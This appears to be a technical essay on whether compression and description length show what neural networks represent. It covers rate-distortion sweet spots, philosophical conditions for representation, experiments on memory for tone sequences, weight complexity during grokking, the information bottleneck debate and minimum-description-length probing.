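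The method required too many computing resources for large networks because each component was as big as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead splits each weight matrix into matrices that are each the product of one column and one row of numbers, and groups them afterwards. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a version of this method on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Chinchilla. The components they found were often easy to interpret. For example, two together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Many components in the attention layers spanned several attention heads, so dividing the network into heads would have split them.

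Bushnaq and colleagues also made the test of each decomposition stricter. Removing any combination of components that are unnecessary for a given input should not change the model's output. The earlier method tried random combinations and could miss a rare one that changed the output, so the new method searches for the combination that changes it most. As a further check, they edited some components by hand, and this changed how the model predicts emotions in the way they intended.

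They describe components that pass all their tests as strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms. In a footnote, they add that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Dennett's criterion would count the components as real patterns because they shorten the description. The removal tests and the edits provide a different kind of evidence because they show how changing a component affects the network's output. An ellipse shortens the description of a planet's orbit, but it is not a part of the planet that anyone could remove to test whether the planet represents its orbit.

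## The view that a compressed state is a representation only when it is used

Dennett's short descriptions belong to an observer, but a system can also contain compressed signals. Martínez, in *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots* (2019), comes closest to defining representation by how efficiently such a signal compresses its source. Even his definition depends on how the system uses the signal, because that determines which errors matter.

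### Compression that allows errors

A monkey's alarm call leaves out most of what the monkey saw. Biologists usually describe vervet monkeys as having three calls, for leopards, eagles and snakes. A choice among three calls carries at most 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), far too few to describe how a particular leopard is approaching. Martínez thinks representations in general leave out detail in this way, so he starts from the theory of lossy compression.

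In rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon introduced, a source produces messages, an encoder turns each message into a signal, and a decoder turns the signal into an estimate of the message. The rate is the number of bits the signal uses per message. The distortion is a score for the decoder's errors, averaged over many messages. The rate-distortion function, R(D), is the lowest rate at which any encoder and decoder can keep the distortion at or below D.

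For a fair coin, let the distortion be the fraction of tosses that the decoder gets wrong. Then, for D up to one half,

R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

H(D) is the number of bits per toss needed to record which tosses are wrong. If we allow no errors, the rate is 1 bit per toss. With 10 per cent errors, H(D) is 0.47 and the rate falls to about 0.53. The rate is about 0.19 at 25 per cent and zero at 50 per cent, because the decoder can get half the tosses right by guessing.

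The obvious way to get 10 per cent errors is to send 80 per cent of the tosses and let the recipient guess the rest, which takes 0.8 bits per toss. To do better, the sender and recipient can agree on a numbered list of possible records of 1,000 tosses, and the sender can transmit the number of the listed record closest to the real one. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records, and roughly 2⁴⁶⁹ of them differ from any given record in at most 100 places. The list therefore needs at least about 2⁵³¹ entries to have one that close to every record, and sending an entry's number takes about 531 bits, or 0.531 per toss. Shannon proved that, for long enough records, a code can get as close to this rate as we like.

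### Sweet spots

The curve for the coin is smooth, so extra bits never suddenly become less useful. Martínez contrasts the coin with a simplified version of the monkeys' world, which has two kinds of predator. Each kind has five properties. One is present half the time, and the other four each match it 95 per cent of the time. The state of this world therefore consists of ten yes-or-no facts, and the distortion is the fraction of them that the decoder gets wrong.

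Without a signal, the decoder gets half the facts wrong. With 2 bits, the encoder can report, for each predator, whether most of its properties are present. The decoder then assumes that each predator has either all five properties or none. On the model's probabilities, this leaves about 4 per cent of the facts wrong. Correcting these errors takes another 2.3 bits, because each of the eight matching properties can deviate independently. So the first 2 bits remove 46 percentage points of error, and the next 2.3 remove only 4. Martínez calls a point like this, after which extra bits are much less useful, a "sweet spot".

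He proposes that a signal is a representation if the rate-distortion curve for the task has a sweet spot and the signal belongs to a coding strategy close to it. An encoder that checked only one of each predator's matching properties would also use 2 bits, but nearly 7 per cent of the facts would be wrong, so its signals would not qualify.

The distortion measure depends on how a signal is used. Suppose a monkey has one fixed response to predators, and only one property of a predator matters for that response. Errors about the other properties then add no distortion, the rate-distortion curve is the same as for a coin, and the sweet spot disappears. If a monkey instead responds to a predator in many ways, depending on the circumstances, most of the properties matter and the sweet spot returns. We could not tell these monkeys apart by measuring how compressed their signals are.

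Whether a state meets the definition also depends on how we describe the source, even if the network stays the same. For example, a translation network might have a state that records whether a text is in French or English. There is no sweet spot if we treat the language as a single yes-or-no fact, but there probably is one if we treat it as a cluster of properties, such as typical words, accents and word order.

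### The cost of encoding and decoding

Martínez (2025) argues in *The information-processing perspective on representation* that representations are signals whose purpose is to transmit information. Smoke carries information about fire, but nothing shaped it to do so. A signal that comes close to the lowest possible rate for a given distortion is good evidence that evolution or learning shaped it for transmission, because getting that close is a difficult engineering problem. Martínez cites a 2015 study by Palmer and colleagues of ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the retina. The cells appeared to efficiently keep the information about the past that helps predict the future.

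This version of the theory adds a third cost, the computational complexity of the encoder and decoder. Martínez justifies it by asking where the brain represents whether a car is in view. If we look for the cells that carry the most information about cars, we find them in the retina, because later stages of vision can lose information about the image but can't add any. The later stages put the information into a form that a simple decoder can read. Similarly, the numeral 37 makes it easy to read off a number's tens and units, while its binary form, 100101, does the same for the powers of two. The two numerals have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program converts one into the other.

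Martínez calls the set of best possible trade-offs between rate, distortion and complexity the "representational surface". He thinks that two-part codes lie on this surface. On his account, the model corresponds roughly to the encoder and decoder, and the description of the data given the model corresponds roughly to the signals. But two-part codes normally reproduce the data exactly, which most signals in cognition do not do.

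The distortion measure poses a more serious difficulty for the theory. Martínez concedes in a note that any system is efficient by some measure if we can choose the measure freely. A broken thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, for example, is a perfect code for someone who doesn't care about the temperature. He therefore ties the measure to what natural selection, or some other process of reinforcement, has favoured. For a neural network, the obvious choice seems to be the training loss, which scores only the network's final outputs. To find out which errors in an intermediate state matter, we therefore have to know what the later layers do with that state.

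### The conditions of Yetman and Harding

According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), theories of representation have converged on two main conditions. A state must carry information about the thing it represents, and that information must guide what the system does.

Yetman objects to using the word "representation" for every state that helps cause the output. The philosopher William Ramsey makes a similar complaint in a 2017 passage that Yetman quotes, saying that the representational theory of mind is becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which he considers vacuous. A calculator's battery voltage, for example, affects every answer but does not stand for any of the numbers.

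Yetman's four conditions are meant to avoid this. Jacqueline Harding had proposed three similar criteria in 2023 for research on language models. In the table, R is the internal state, S is the system and z is what R represents.

| Yetman's condition | Requirement | Harding's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Information | R carries information about z | Information |
| Exploitability | S is able to use that information | Implied by use |
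| Behaviour | Using it enables S to behave robustly in matters that involve z | Use |
| Role | R is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour | Use |
| None | R could be wrong about z | Misrepresentation |

Yetman claims that his conditions are jointly sufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary. A state that fails one of them might therefore still be a representation. He also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a particular task. If someone has a map of Toronto, the map should help explain how she gets between any two points in the city, not just how she made one trip.

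Compression measures bear most directly on information. Yetman defines it as mutual information,

I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z|R),

where H(z) is the average number of bits needed to encode z, and H(z|R) is the average number needed by someone who already has R. Suppose that half of a network's input texts are in French and half in English. Encoding the language takes 1 bit per text. If it takes 0.1 bits on average once we have the activations, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about the language. But Yetman's condition is very weak, since any value above zero satisfies it. His map of Toronto meets it for the ink as well as for the streets.

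Exploitability is harder to establish. If the activations contained an encrypted record of the language, they would carry the full bit, but no layer without the key could use it. Including the decoder's description length in the code gives some evidence of exploitability, because information that a very simple decoder can read is probably not encrypted. Yetman argues that if a small probe can decode some information, a much larger network can exploit it. This argument shows only that a network could learn to read the information. After training, the weights are fixed, and the next layer may ignore the part of the state that the probe reads.

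A short code for the network's outputs is relevant evidence for the behaviour condition if we choose the test cases well. Yetman discusses a 2019 study of BERT, which found that the model often judged a second sentence to follow from a first if the second used only words from the first. By this rule, "the dog chased the cat" implies "the cat chased the dog". The rule works on common test sets, so it would give a short code for their answers, but it fails on sentences chosen to break it. Yetman concludes that how robust a behaviour is depends on the tasks we are trying to explain.

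A code length cannot establish the role condition by itself, because doing so requires changing the state. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that completes "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". They cite a 2022 experiment by Lasri and colleagues, who erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations and found that the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. One could measure the damage as the extra bits the model needs to encode the correct verbs, but the evidence that the state plays a causal role would come from the erasure, not from measuring the damage in bits.

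### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog to explain the case for Harding's third criterion. Flies trigger a certain state in the frog's brain, and bees sometimes do too. If the state represents whatever triggers it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. The usual solution is that the state represents what evolution or learning selected it to detect. If it was selected to detect flies, the frog misrepresents a bee when the bee triggers it.

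Harding, like the philosopher Nicholas Shea, thinks that correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman rejects this link. Someone who reads an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will still work for a driver who stays on the highways. How a representation affects behaviour therefore depends on how the system uses it.

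Yetman is right about that, but Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible in principle. Yetman's highway map is wrong about most of the city, so it meets the criterion even though it never misleads the driver. If a representation could not be wrong, it would be hard to say how it differs from an ordinary effect, such as the warmth of a stone in the sun.

Compression measures don't help identify errors. Suppose a state is 1 for French texts and 0 for English ones, and later layers treat 1 as French and 0 as English. If a fault swaps the two values, the state is always wrong, but it still carries exactly 1 bit about the language, because each value still corresponds to one language. A distortion measure would detect the fault if it compared the network's output with the true language, but only because we had specified what counts as correct.

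Millière and Buckner suggest a test for misrepresentation. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe trained to detect grammatical number classifies the model's state as plural. If changing the state to singular makes the model write the right verb, the incorrect state probably caused the original mistake. Calling the state incorrect assumes that its function is to track grammatical number. Training could have given it that function, since tracking number helps a model predict verbs.

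It is less clear that training on text could give a state the function of tracking something in the world, because next-word prediction rewards a model only for predicting text correctly. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that further training on human preferences can give a state that function. If that argument is correct, learning to compress text may explain why a network represents grammar, but we need to look at its later training to explain why it represents anything beyond the text.

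### Memory for sequences of tones

Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, tested a proposed mental code by checking whether the length of a sequence's description in that code predicts people's mistakes. They suggested that people remember sequences made from two items in a simple internal language. It has instructions to stay on the same item or switch to the other, and it can repeat any instruction or group of instructions, including groups within groups. The complexity of a sequence is the length of its shortest description, where each instruction adds a fixed amount and the digits in each repetition count add more. Because the language is so limited, this complexity, unlike K, can be calculated exactly.

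On this measure, AAABBB and AAABBBAAABBB are equally complex, since each takes two instructions and two digits to describe. On an earlier measure, change complexity, the longer sequence is three times as complex as the shorter one. Complexity estimates based on the coding theorem method are consistently higher for longer sequences. The theories therefore make different predictions about which sequences people will find hard.

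In the first experiment, participants listened repeatedly to each of ten 16-tone sequences, which contained two kinds of tone in equal numbers, and had to respond when a tone was wrong. Sometimes one of the two tones replaced the other, and sometimes a new tone appeared, which listeners could notice without remembering the sequence. Planton and colleagues combined response times and errors into a single score in milliseconds, with higher scores for worse performance.

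Each unit of complexity added about 50 milliseconds to the score for swapped tones, but only 5 for new ones. The correlation between complexity and the average score for swapped tones was 0.98. At the highest level of complexity, participants noticed only 41 per cent of the swaps. Their ratings of how complex the sequences were had a correlation of 0.94 with the measure.

A listener might do well without any such language by learning how often each tone follows the other, which would make an unlikely transition easy to notice. Planton and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that included both complexity and the surprise of the wrong tone, based on these transition probabilities. The table shows how much the score changed with each.

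| Experiment | Length of sequence | Per unit of complexity | Per unit of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 tones | +52 ms | +7 ms (not significant) |
| 2 | 12 tones | +24 ms | −43 ms |
| 3 | 8 tones | +11 ms | −32 ms |
| 4 | 6 tones | +1 ms (not significant) | −15 ms |
| 5 | 8 tones or images | +25 ms | −37 ms |

In the first four experiments, complexity mattered less as the sequences got shorter. Planton and colleagues had predicted this, because people can remember a few tones without compressing them. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the effect of complexity was more than twice as large in the fifth experiment as in the third. Surprise had a significant effect in every experiment except the first, and it became significant there too when Planton and colleagues left out violations involving transitions that never occurred in the original sequence. So people seem to use transition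 probabilities as well as a compressed description. The proposed language fitted the data better than six earlier measures of complexity.

The language is not exactly right, however. With 12 tones, the correlation between complexity and the score for swapped tones fell to 0.63. People found ABBAABABBAAB harder than the theory predicted, both when they rated it and when they listened for mistakes. More generally, people tended to score worse than predicted on sequences that seemed more complex than predicted, so the language misses something systematic about how people remember them.

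These results are better evidence of an internal code than a short description of someone's behaviour would be. The length of a description of a planet's orbit has no effect on how closely the planet follows that orbit. But if people make more mistakes when a description in a particular language is longer, something in their memory probably works like that language. However, the experiments did not identify the state that stores the description or change it to see what would happen, so they did not test Yetman's role condition.

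*Surprise response as a probe for compressed memory states* (Levi-Aharoni, Shriki and Tishby, 2020) looks for compressed memories in brain activity. It models memory for sequences as lossy compression and applies the models to the brain's electrical response to new or rare stimuli. This response may reveal what a person has retained.

### The same test on a network

One could repeat Planton's experiment with a neural network, but the network would need similar memory limits. A language model that can look back at an earlier copy of the sequence could copy the next tone from it, however complex the sequence was. A fairer test would use a network that has to carry the sequence in a small internal state, or one that cannot look back at earlier copies.

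The sequences would need the same length and similar transition probabilities but different complexities. Researchers should also fix the language, and how much each of its operations adds to complexity, beforehand, because with short sequences they could probably find some language that fits almost any pattern of errors. They could compare the probabilities the network gives to the right and wrong tones at each position, instead of asking it to respond to a wrong tone. If the network uses a code like the one Planton and colleagues propose, it should distinguish right from wrong tones less well as complexity increases, even after allowing for transition probabilities and rival measures of complexity.

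Researchers could also use the network to test the role condition. Suppose it has learned to repeat AAABBB. If it uses the proposed code, it should have a state that records how many As it has received in the current group. Researchers could look for this state with a probe and, after the second A, change it from two to three. If the network uses the state as a count, it should now predict B instead of a third A. Changes of the same size to other parts of the activations should not have this effect.

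## What the compressibility of a network's weights and activations shows

A network that has learned a rule might take fewer bits to describe than one that has memorised a list of answers. If so, we could tell which a network has done by compressing it. Researchers have tested this idea most closely on small networks that learn arithmetic, because the rule is known and it is clear when a network starts to follow it.

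### Complexity during grokking

Grokking is a late jump from memorising to generalising. A network learning modular arithmetic soon answers all its training questions correctly but gets most new ones wrong. Much later, it begins to answer the new ones correctly too. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues measured how the complexity of networks changes during this process. They trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Each operation has 113 × 113 = 12,769 questions, and the networks trained on 20 or 30 per cent of them.

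Compressing the weights directly reveals very little. They start at random values and training adds more randomness, so the size of the compressed file hardly changes. Two common proxies for complexity are no better, as DeMoss and colleagues explain in a summary of their work. The number of weights stays the same throughout training. The norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, is higher for a network whose weights are all 10 than for one whose weights are all 1, although both networks are very simple.

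DeMoss and colleagues therefore use lossy compression. They look for a simpler set of weights that does almost as well on the training data, and compress that instead. First, they approximate each matrix of weights by a sum of a few matrices, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. A matrix with 128 rows and 512 columns has 65,536 entries, but a sum of ten such products can be stored as 6,400 numbers. Then they round the numbers to multiples of a fixed step. If the training loss has changed by less than a chosen limit, they compress the result with bzip2, a standard file compressor. An automatic search tries different degrees of approximation and rounding, and keeps the smallest file.

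These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods. Their size rose while the networks memorised the training questions and fell as the networks began to generalise. As a control, DeMoss and colleagues trained networks without regularisation, which is any pressure during training towards simpler weights. The complexity of these networks rose and stayed high, and they never generalised.

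The measure rises at first because it starts low. It reflects how much detail is needed to match a network's current performance, and an untrained network performs no better than chance. A network whose weights are all zero does equally well and compresses to almost nothing, so it is an acceptable approximation to the untrained network, even though the untrained network's weights are random.

The fall in complexity is harder to interpret because the main regularisation method encourages the same properties that lower measured complexity. It penalises matrices that need many products to approximate, and it adds noise to the weights during training so that fine differences between them can't matter. Some of the fall may therefore come directly from the regulariser, but the regulariser alone can't explain the timing, because it was also applied while complexity was rising. Networks with only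 weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, also grokked. For these networks, rounding without the matrix approximation missed the rise and fall on addition and subtraction, so whether the pattern appears depends on how good the compressor is.

The control does not show that regularisation is necessary either. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) cites earlier work showing that neural networks can grok without explicit regularisation, and reports grokking in other kinds of model. It suggests that grokking happens when accurate but complex solutions are easy to reach from the starting point and accurate, simple ones are hard to reach.

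The small files also don't show that the networks stored less than a table of answers. The published dimensions imply that the one-layer networks have about 226,000 weights, which take 7.2 million bits at 32 bits each. A file 40 times smaller would still take about 180,000 bits. Listing the answers to all 12,769 addition questions takes about 87,000 bits, and listing those in the training set takes about 17,000. This calculation is rough, but it is consistent with what DeMoss and colleagues report, which is that their files were too large for a standard formula that bounds a network's error on new questions by its complexity to guarantee anything.

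The size of a compressed file is only an upper bound on the information in a network, so these networks may contain much less. The evidence that they found the rule is their correct answers to questions they had never seen. The change in file size shows that they also became simpler at about the same time.

Some other measures of complexity in this field are not code lengths. *NeuralGrok* (2025), which presents a method for speeding up grokking, sums −|w| ln |w| over all the weights w and calls the total an entropy. A weight of 1 adds nothing to this total, and a weight of 10 adds about −23. A fall in such a score doesn't show that fewer bits are needed.

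### Estimates from small blocks

The block decomposition method, which adds up complexity estimates for small blocks of bits, suits binarised networks, whose weights take only two values. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, used it to test whether training simplifies a network's weights. They trained 200 copies of each network and tracked the block decomposition and entropy of its weights, both computed from four-by-four blocks. Entropy depends only on how often each block occurs. They then calculated each measure's correlation with the training loss, where a correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion.

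The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for these correlations.

| Training data | Weights | Entropy | Block decomposition | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 872 | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.77 to 0.86 | 52% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,872 | 0.74 to 0.79 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 80% |
| Handwritten digits | 21,632 | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.92 to 0.93 | 89% |
| Pictures of clothing | 3,872 | 0.03 to 0.17 | 0.30 to 0.46 | 73% |
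| Artificial wave signals | 5,440 | 0.36 to 0.45 | 0.71 to 0.77 | 97% |
| Phone motion sensors | 4,544 | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.74 | 74% |
| Digits with shuffled labels | 3,872 | 0.60 to 0.66 | 0.65 to 0.71 | – |
| Random inputs and labels | 3,872 | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.79 | – |

Block decomposition followed the loss more closely than entropy did on the digit, clothing and wave data, but not on the sensor data. With random inputs and labels, it had no advantage. In an earlier version of the study, Sakabe and colleagues (2025) found that entropy followed the loss slightly more closely on random data. They conclude that block decomposition detects structure that a network has learned, while entropy mainly reflects memorisation.

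But the controls also show that complexity can fall along with the loss when there is no rule to learn. The correlation for block decomposition was much higher on random data than on pictures of clothing, even though the networks trained on clothing classified 73 per cent of new pictures correctly. A close match between complexity and loss is therefore not a sign that a network has found a rule, though the gap between the two measures might be.

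That gap may also have a simpler cause. The 872 weights of the smallest network make at most 54 blocks, and there are 65,536 possible blocks, so almost every block is different at the start of training. Entropy can hardly change until some blocks become identical, whereas block decomposition also changes when an irregular block becomes more regular. A cruder count of neighbouring weights with the same value might also detect that increase in regularity. Sakabe and colleagues leave comparisons with other complexity measures to future work.

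The correlations don't show how much simpler the networks became. Sakabe and colleagues rescaled each measure to a range of 0 to 1 within each training run before calculating the correlations, so a fall of 1 per cent could give the same correlation as a fall of 50 per cent. They say that their results neither prove algorithmic compression nor directly measure description length.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues extend the method to networks with ordinary weights. They round each weight to one of, say, 256 levels and write the level as eight bits. They then collect the first bit of every weight into one grid, the second bits into another, and so on, and apply block decomposition to each grid. They divide the total by the score of random weights, so that a random network scores about 1. This method works on networks with up to a billion weights. At this scale, neither gzip nor reducing each weight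 to a single bit, as for a binarised network, gave estimates that followed learning.

By this measure, networks trained on more pictures of clothing had simpler weights and classified new pictures better. Complexity rose again when a network began to overfit. The largest network's complexity probably fell by about 5 per cent, although Bakhtiarifard and colleagues write that it fell to about 5 per cent of its initial value. Elsewhere in their paper, a trained network's complexity is about 95.5 per cent of that of random weights, and the lower-order bits of trained weights look almost random.

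Those lower-order bits are also mostly unnecessary. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues cut the weights of five image classifiers to between four and six bits, and the classifiers lost little accuracy. Most of the apparent complexity of trained weights therefore has little to do with what the networks do. This is why DeMoss and colleagues had to remove so much detail before they could see any pattern.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues repeated the grokking experiment with arithmetic modulo 97. Complexity stayed high while the network failed on new questions, started falling once its loss on them had reached zero, and kept falling. If this order is typical, simpler weights can't be what first makes a network generalise. The network may learn the rule first and lose what remains of its memorised answers later.

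### The smallest weights that compute a function

Weight decay often helps networks to generalise, and a recent theorem suggests a reason. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers all the networks of a certain kind that compute a given function f, and takes the one with the smallest weights. If δ is the smallest non-zero size that a weight can have, and N is the sum of |w/δ|^p over all the weights w of that network, for a fixed p of at least 1, then

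N ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. For example, a function whose shortest program is a million bits long would need roughly 50,000 weights of the smallest size.

The logarithm appears because most of the information is in the positions of the non-zero weights. A single non-zero weight in a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix can record 20 bits by its position, since there are about a million positions to choose from. Musat turns a program into a network by writing the program's bits into the positions of non-zero weights and adding a small circuit that reads and runs them. He turns a network into a program by listing its non-zero weights, each of which takes about log₂ N bits to locate. The two constructions give the same answer for large programs.

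The theorem assumes that the network applies the same layers repeatedly, has as much working memory as it needs, and stores every weight at a fixed precision. Without repetition and unlimited memory, a network can't run every program. Most trained networks don't meet these conditions, and even for one that does, we learn little about its complexity from the theorem. The theorem applies to the smallest possible network for a function, and the trained network may be much larger. Adding a big circuit that never affects the output raises the norm without changing the function. The norm of a given network therefore gives only an upper bound on K(f), just as the size of a compressed file gives only an upper bound on the complexity of the original file.

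No general method can find the smallest network either, because such a method would give a way to estimate K from below. Musat also shows that training with weight decay would produce a nearly optimal two-part code if it reached the global optimum and the decay strength were set correctly. But the correct strength depends on the length of the optimal code, which nobody knows beforehand, and the theorem does not cover the solutions that training finds in practice.

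### The information bottleneck

An older dispute concerns the compression of activations. Let X be a network's input, Y the correct label, and T the activations of a hidden layer. The mutual information I(X;T) is the number of bits that the activations carry about the input, and I(T;Y) is the number they carry about the label. The information bottleneck method looks for a T that maximises

I(T;Y) − βI(X;T),

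where β is the penalty for each bit kept about the input. For handwritten digits, the ideal T would keep what distinguishes a 3 from an 8 and discard details such as the thickness of the pen.

Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that deep networks learn in this way. Two years later, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported an experiment that seemed to confirm this. As *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) recounts, they tracked both quantities while a small network trained. At first both rose, as the layers learned about the inputs and the labels. In a second phase, the layers lost information about the input, although nothing in the training procedure explicitly required it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this compression is what allows deep networks to generalise.

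In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different activation function, the formula that turns the sum of a unit's inputs into its output. They replaced the original network's tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, with ReLU, which changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the compression phase then disappeared, except in the last layer, whose activation function was also bounded. The ReLU networks still generalised well, as *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) notes, so the compression phase could not be the general explanation for why networks generalise.

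The reason lies in how researchers estimated the information. Suppose there are 4,096 equally likely inputs, and each produces different activations. Anyone who knows the exact activations can identify the input, so I(X;T) is 12 bits, however similar the activations are. It stays at 12 bits throughout training unless two inputs start to produce exactly the same activations. I(X;T) is usually infinite for inputs that vary continuously.

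Researchers divided the range of each activation into bins and treated all the values in a bin as equal, so that the estimate could change. As the weights of a tanh network grow, many of its activations move close to −1 or 1, where they fall into the same bins, and the estimate drops. ReLU has no upper limit near which activations can collect. In both kinds of network, the exact activations may still identify every input.

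The binned estimate may still measure something real. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues showed in 2018 that such estimates can track how activations cluster, rather than any loss of information. Clustering concerns how the activations are arranged, not how many bits they carry, but it could matter to the later layers because a simple decoder can separate two tight groups more easily than two scattered ones.

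Later experiments have given inconsistent results. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used an estimator that adapts its bins to the activations. It found compression in some ReLU networks and with several other activation functions that have no upper limit, but the average over 50 ReLU networks showed no distinct phases. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh. In 2020, Shwartz-Ziv himself and Alexander Alemi studied collections of infinitely wide networks, for which the information can be calculated. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), they did not observe a compression phase.

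One way to avoid the problem is to study networks whose activations can take only a limited number of values, which keeps the mutual information finite. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses this approach and describes many earlier analyses as unreliable even about whether a compression phase exists. Finite mutual information can still be hard to estimate when a layer has many units and there are few samples.

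The evidence linking compression to generalisation has also weakened. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) cites later work in which some networks generalised well without clear compression and others compressed but generalised badly. Some networks that perform well are built so that one can always recover the input from the activations, which shows that good performance does not require a layer to lose information.

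Artemy Kolchinsky, Brendan Tracey and colleagues raise a more basic problem in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018). In most classification tasks, the input fully determines the label, so the best possible T is just a copy of the label. For ten equally common digits, this copy carries 3.32 bits about the input, all of them about the label. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) restates the result that this copy is optimal for every β between 0 and 1.

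To get a T that carries fewer bits, we can toss a coin for each image and report the label if the coin lands heads and a blank if it lands tails. This T carries 1.66 bits about the input, again all about the label, and no other T with so few bits about the input carries more about the label. Yet it contains nothing about the loops or strokes that we would hope to find in a layer that recognises digits. Similarly trivial solutions are almost optimal when the input almost determines the label.

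A perfectly compressed layer may contain no trace of the structure that produced the answer, because the copy of the label is the same however the network arrived at it. In modular addition, for example, a layer that holds only the sum is an optimal bottleneck whether the earlier layers added the two numbers or looked up the answer in a memorised list.

### What the remaining bits are about

In principle, compressing a network's weights can rule out the simplest kind of memorising, which is storing each answer separately. For addition modulo 97, that takes about 62,000 bits. If a network that answered every question correctly fitted into 5,000 bits, including the program that runs it, it would have to be using some regularity in the answers. But its compressed size would not show which regularity, since gzip can shrink the list of answers to less than 5,000 bits just by copying repeated stretches.

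Even the complete file might not be enough to determine what the network's states stand for. For example, a network that adds modulo 12 can compute that nine hours after 7 o'clock is 4 o'clock if its symbols stand for hours. If they stand for the twelve notes of the musical scale, the same network can move a melody into another key. The weights are the same in both cases and take the same number of bits. The cases differ in where the inputs come from and what someone does with the outputs.

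Researchers have had to examine the parts of a network that has grokked to find out how it does arithmetic. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this in 2023 and used their findings to define measures of progress for that particular task. A general measure of complexity has the advantage of applying to any task, but for the same reason it can't show which task a network has learned.

No network is easier to compress than one whose weights are all zero. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues give a 32-by-32 grid of zeros a score of 0.01, compared with about 1 for a random grid, and a larger grid of zeros would score even closer to zero. But the all-zero network's activations are the same for every input, so it fails even the weakest of Yetman's conditions for having a representation.

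## What description-length probes show about encoded properties

Compressing a network's weights does not show which properties of the input its activations encode. To look for a particular property, researchers usually train a probe to predict it from the activations. For example, a probe might use a language model's activations for the word "run" in a sentence to predict whether the word is a noun or a verb there. Even if the probe is nearly always right about new sentences, the model may not have learned about parts of speech.

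Two kinds of control cast doubt on this conclusion. In 2018, Zhang and Bowman found that probes do surprisingly well even on untrained networks. A year later, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, in which each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. For instance, "run" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. A language model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. Yet probes can be about as accurate on control tasks as on real parts of speech.

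Zhang and Bowman brought out the difference by giving their probes less training data. Hewitt and Liang did so by using smaller probes and choosing settings that maximised the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task. But the size of the difference then depends on how much a researcher restricts the probe.

### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov replaced accuracy with code length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to a recipient who has the activations but not the probe. Both the variational and the online code include the bits needed to convey the probe. A probe that memorises arbitrary labels needs many weights or many examples, so its code is long even if the probe is very accurate.

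Suppose we have 1,000 sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present, and want to send the tense of each.

| Labels | What the recipient has | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | No activations | 1,000 |
| Tense | Activations of a trained network | 150 |
| Tense | Activations of an untrained network | 400 |
| A coin toss for each sentence | Activations of the trained network | About 1,000 |

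The trained network's activations save 850 bits, so they carry roughly 0.85 bits or more about the tense of each sentence. The baseline of 1,000 bits is right only because the two tenses are equally common. If 90 per cent of the sentences were past tense, a code based only on this frequency would take about 470 bits, and the activations would save only 320 bits relative to that code.

The coin tosses show that the probe's ability to memorise can't account for the reduction in code length, just as memorising did not shorten the code for random MNIST labels. Hewitt and Liang's control labels differ slightly in that they are compressible, because a word has the same label every time it recurs.

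The untrained network saves 600 bits, so we can't attribute most of the 850-bit saving to training. Clues to tense such as "yesterday" can remain in activations that random weights produce. The remaining difference of 250 bits shows that training made tense easier for this probe to extract. The untrained network's activations may carry just as much information about tense in a form that the probe learns more slowly, so the difference doesn't measure how much information training added.

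### Real labels, control labels and random weights

Voita and Titov tested ELMo, an early language model, on about 950,000 words, each labeled with one of 45 parts of speech. Encoding the labels without a probe takes about 5 million bits. Layer 0 contains a fixed set of numbers for each word, while the numbers in higher layers also depend on the rest of the sentence. The table gives the length of the online code in thousands of bits.

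| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, control labels | Code, real labels | Code, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
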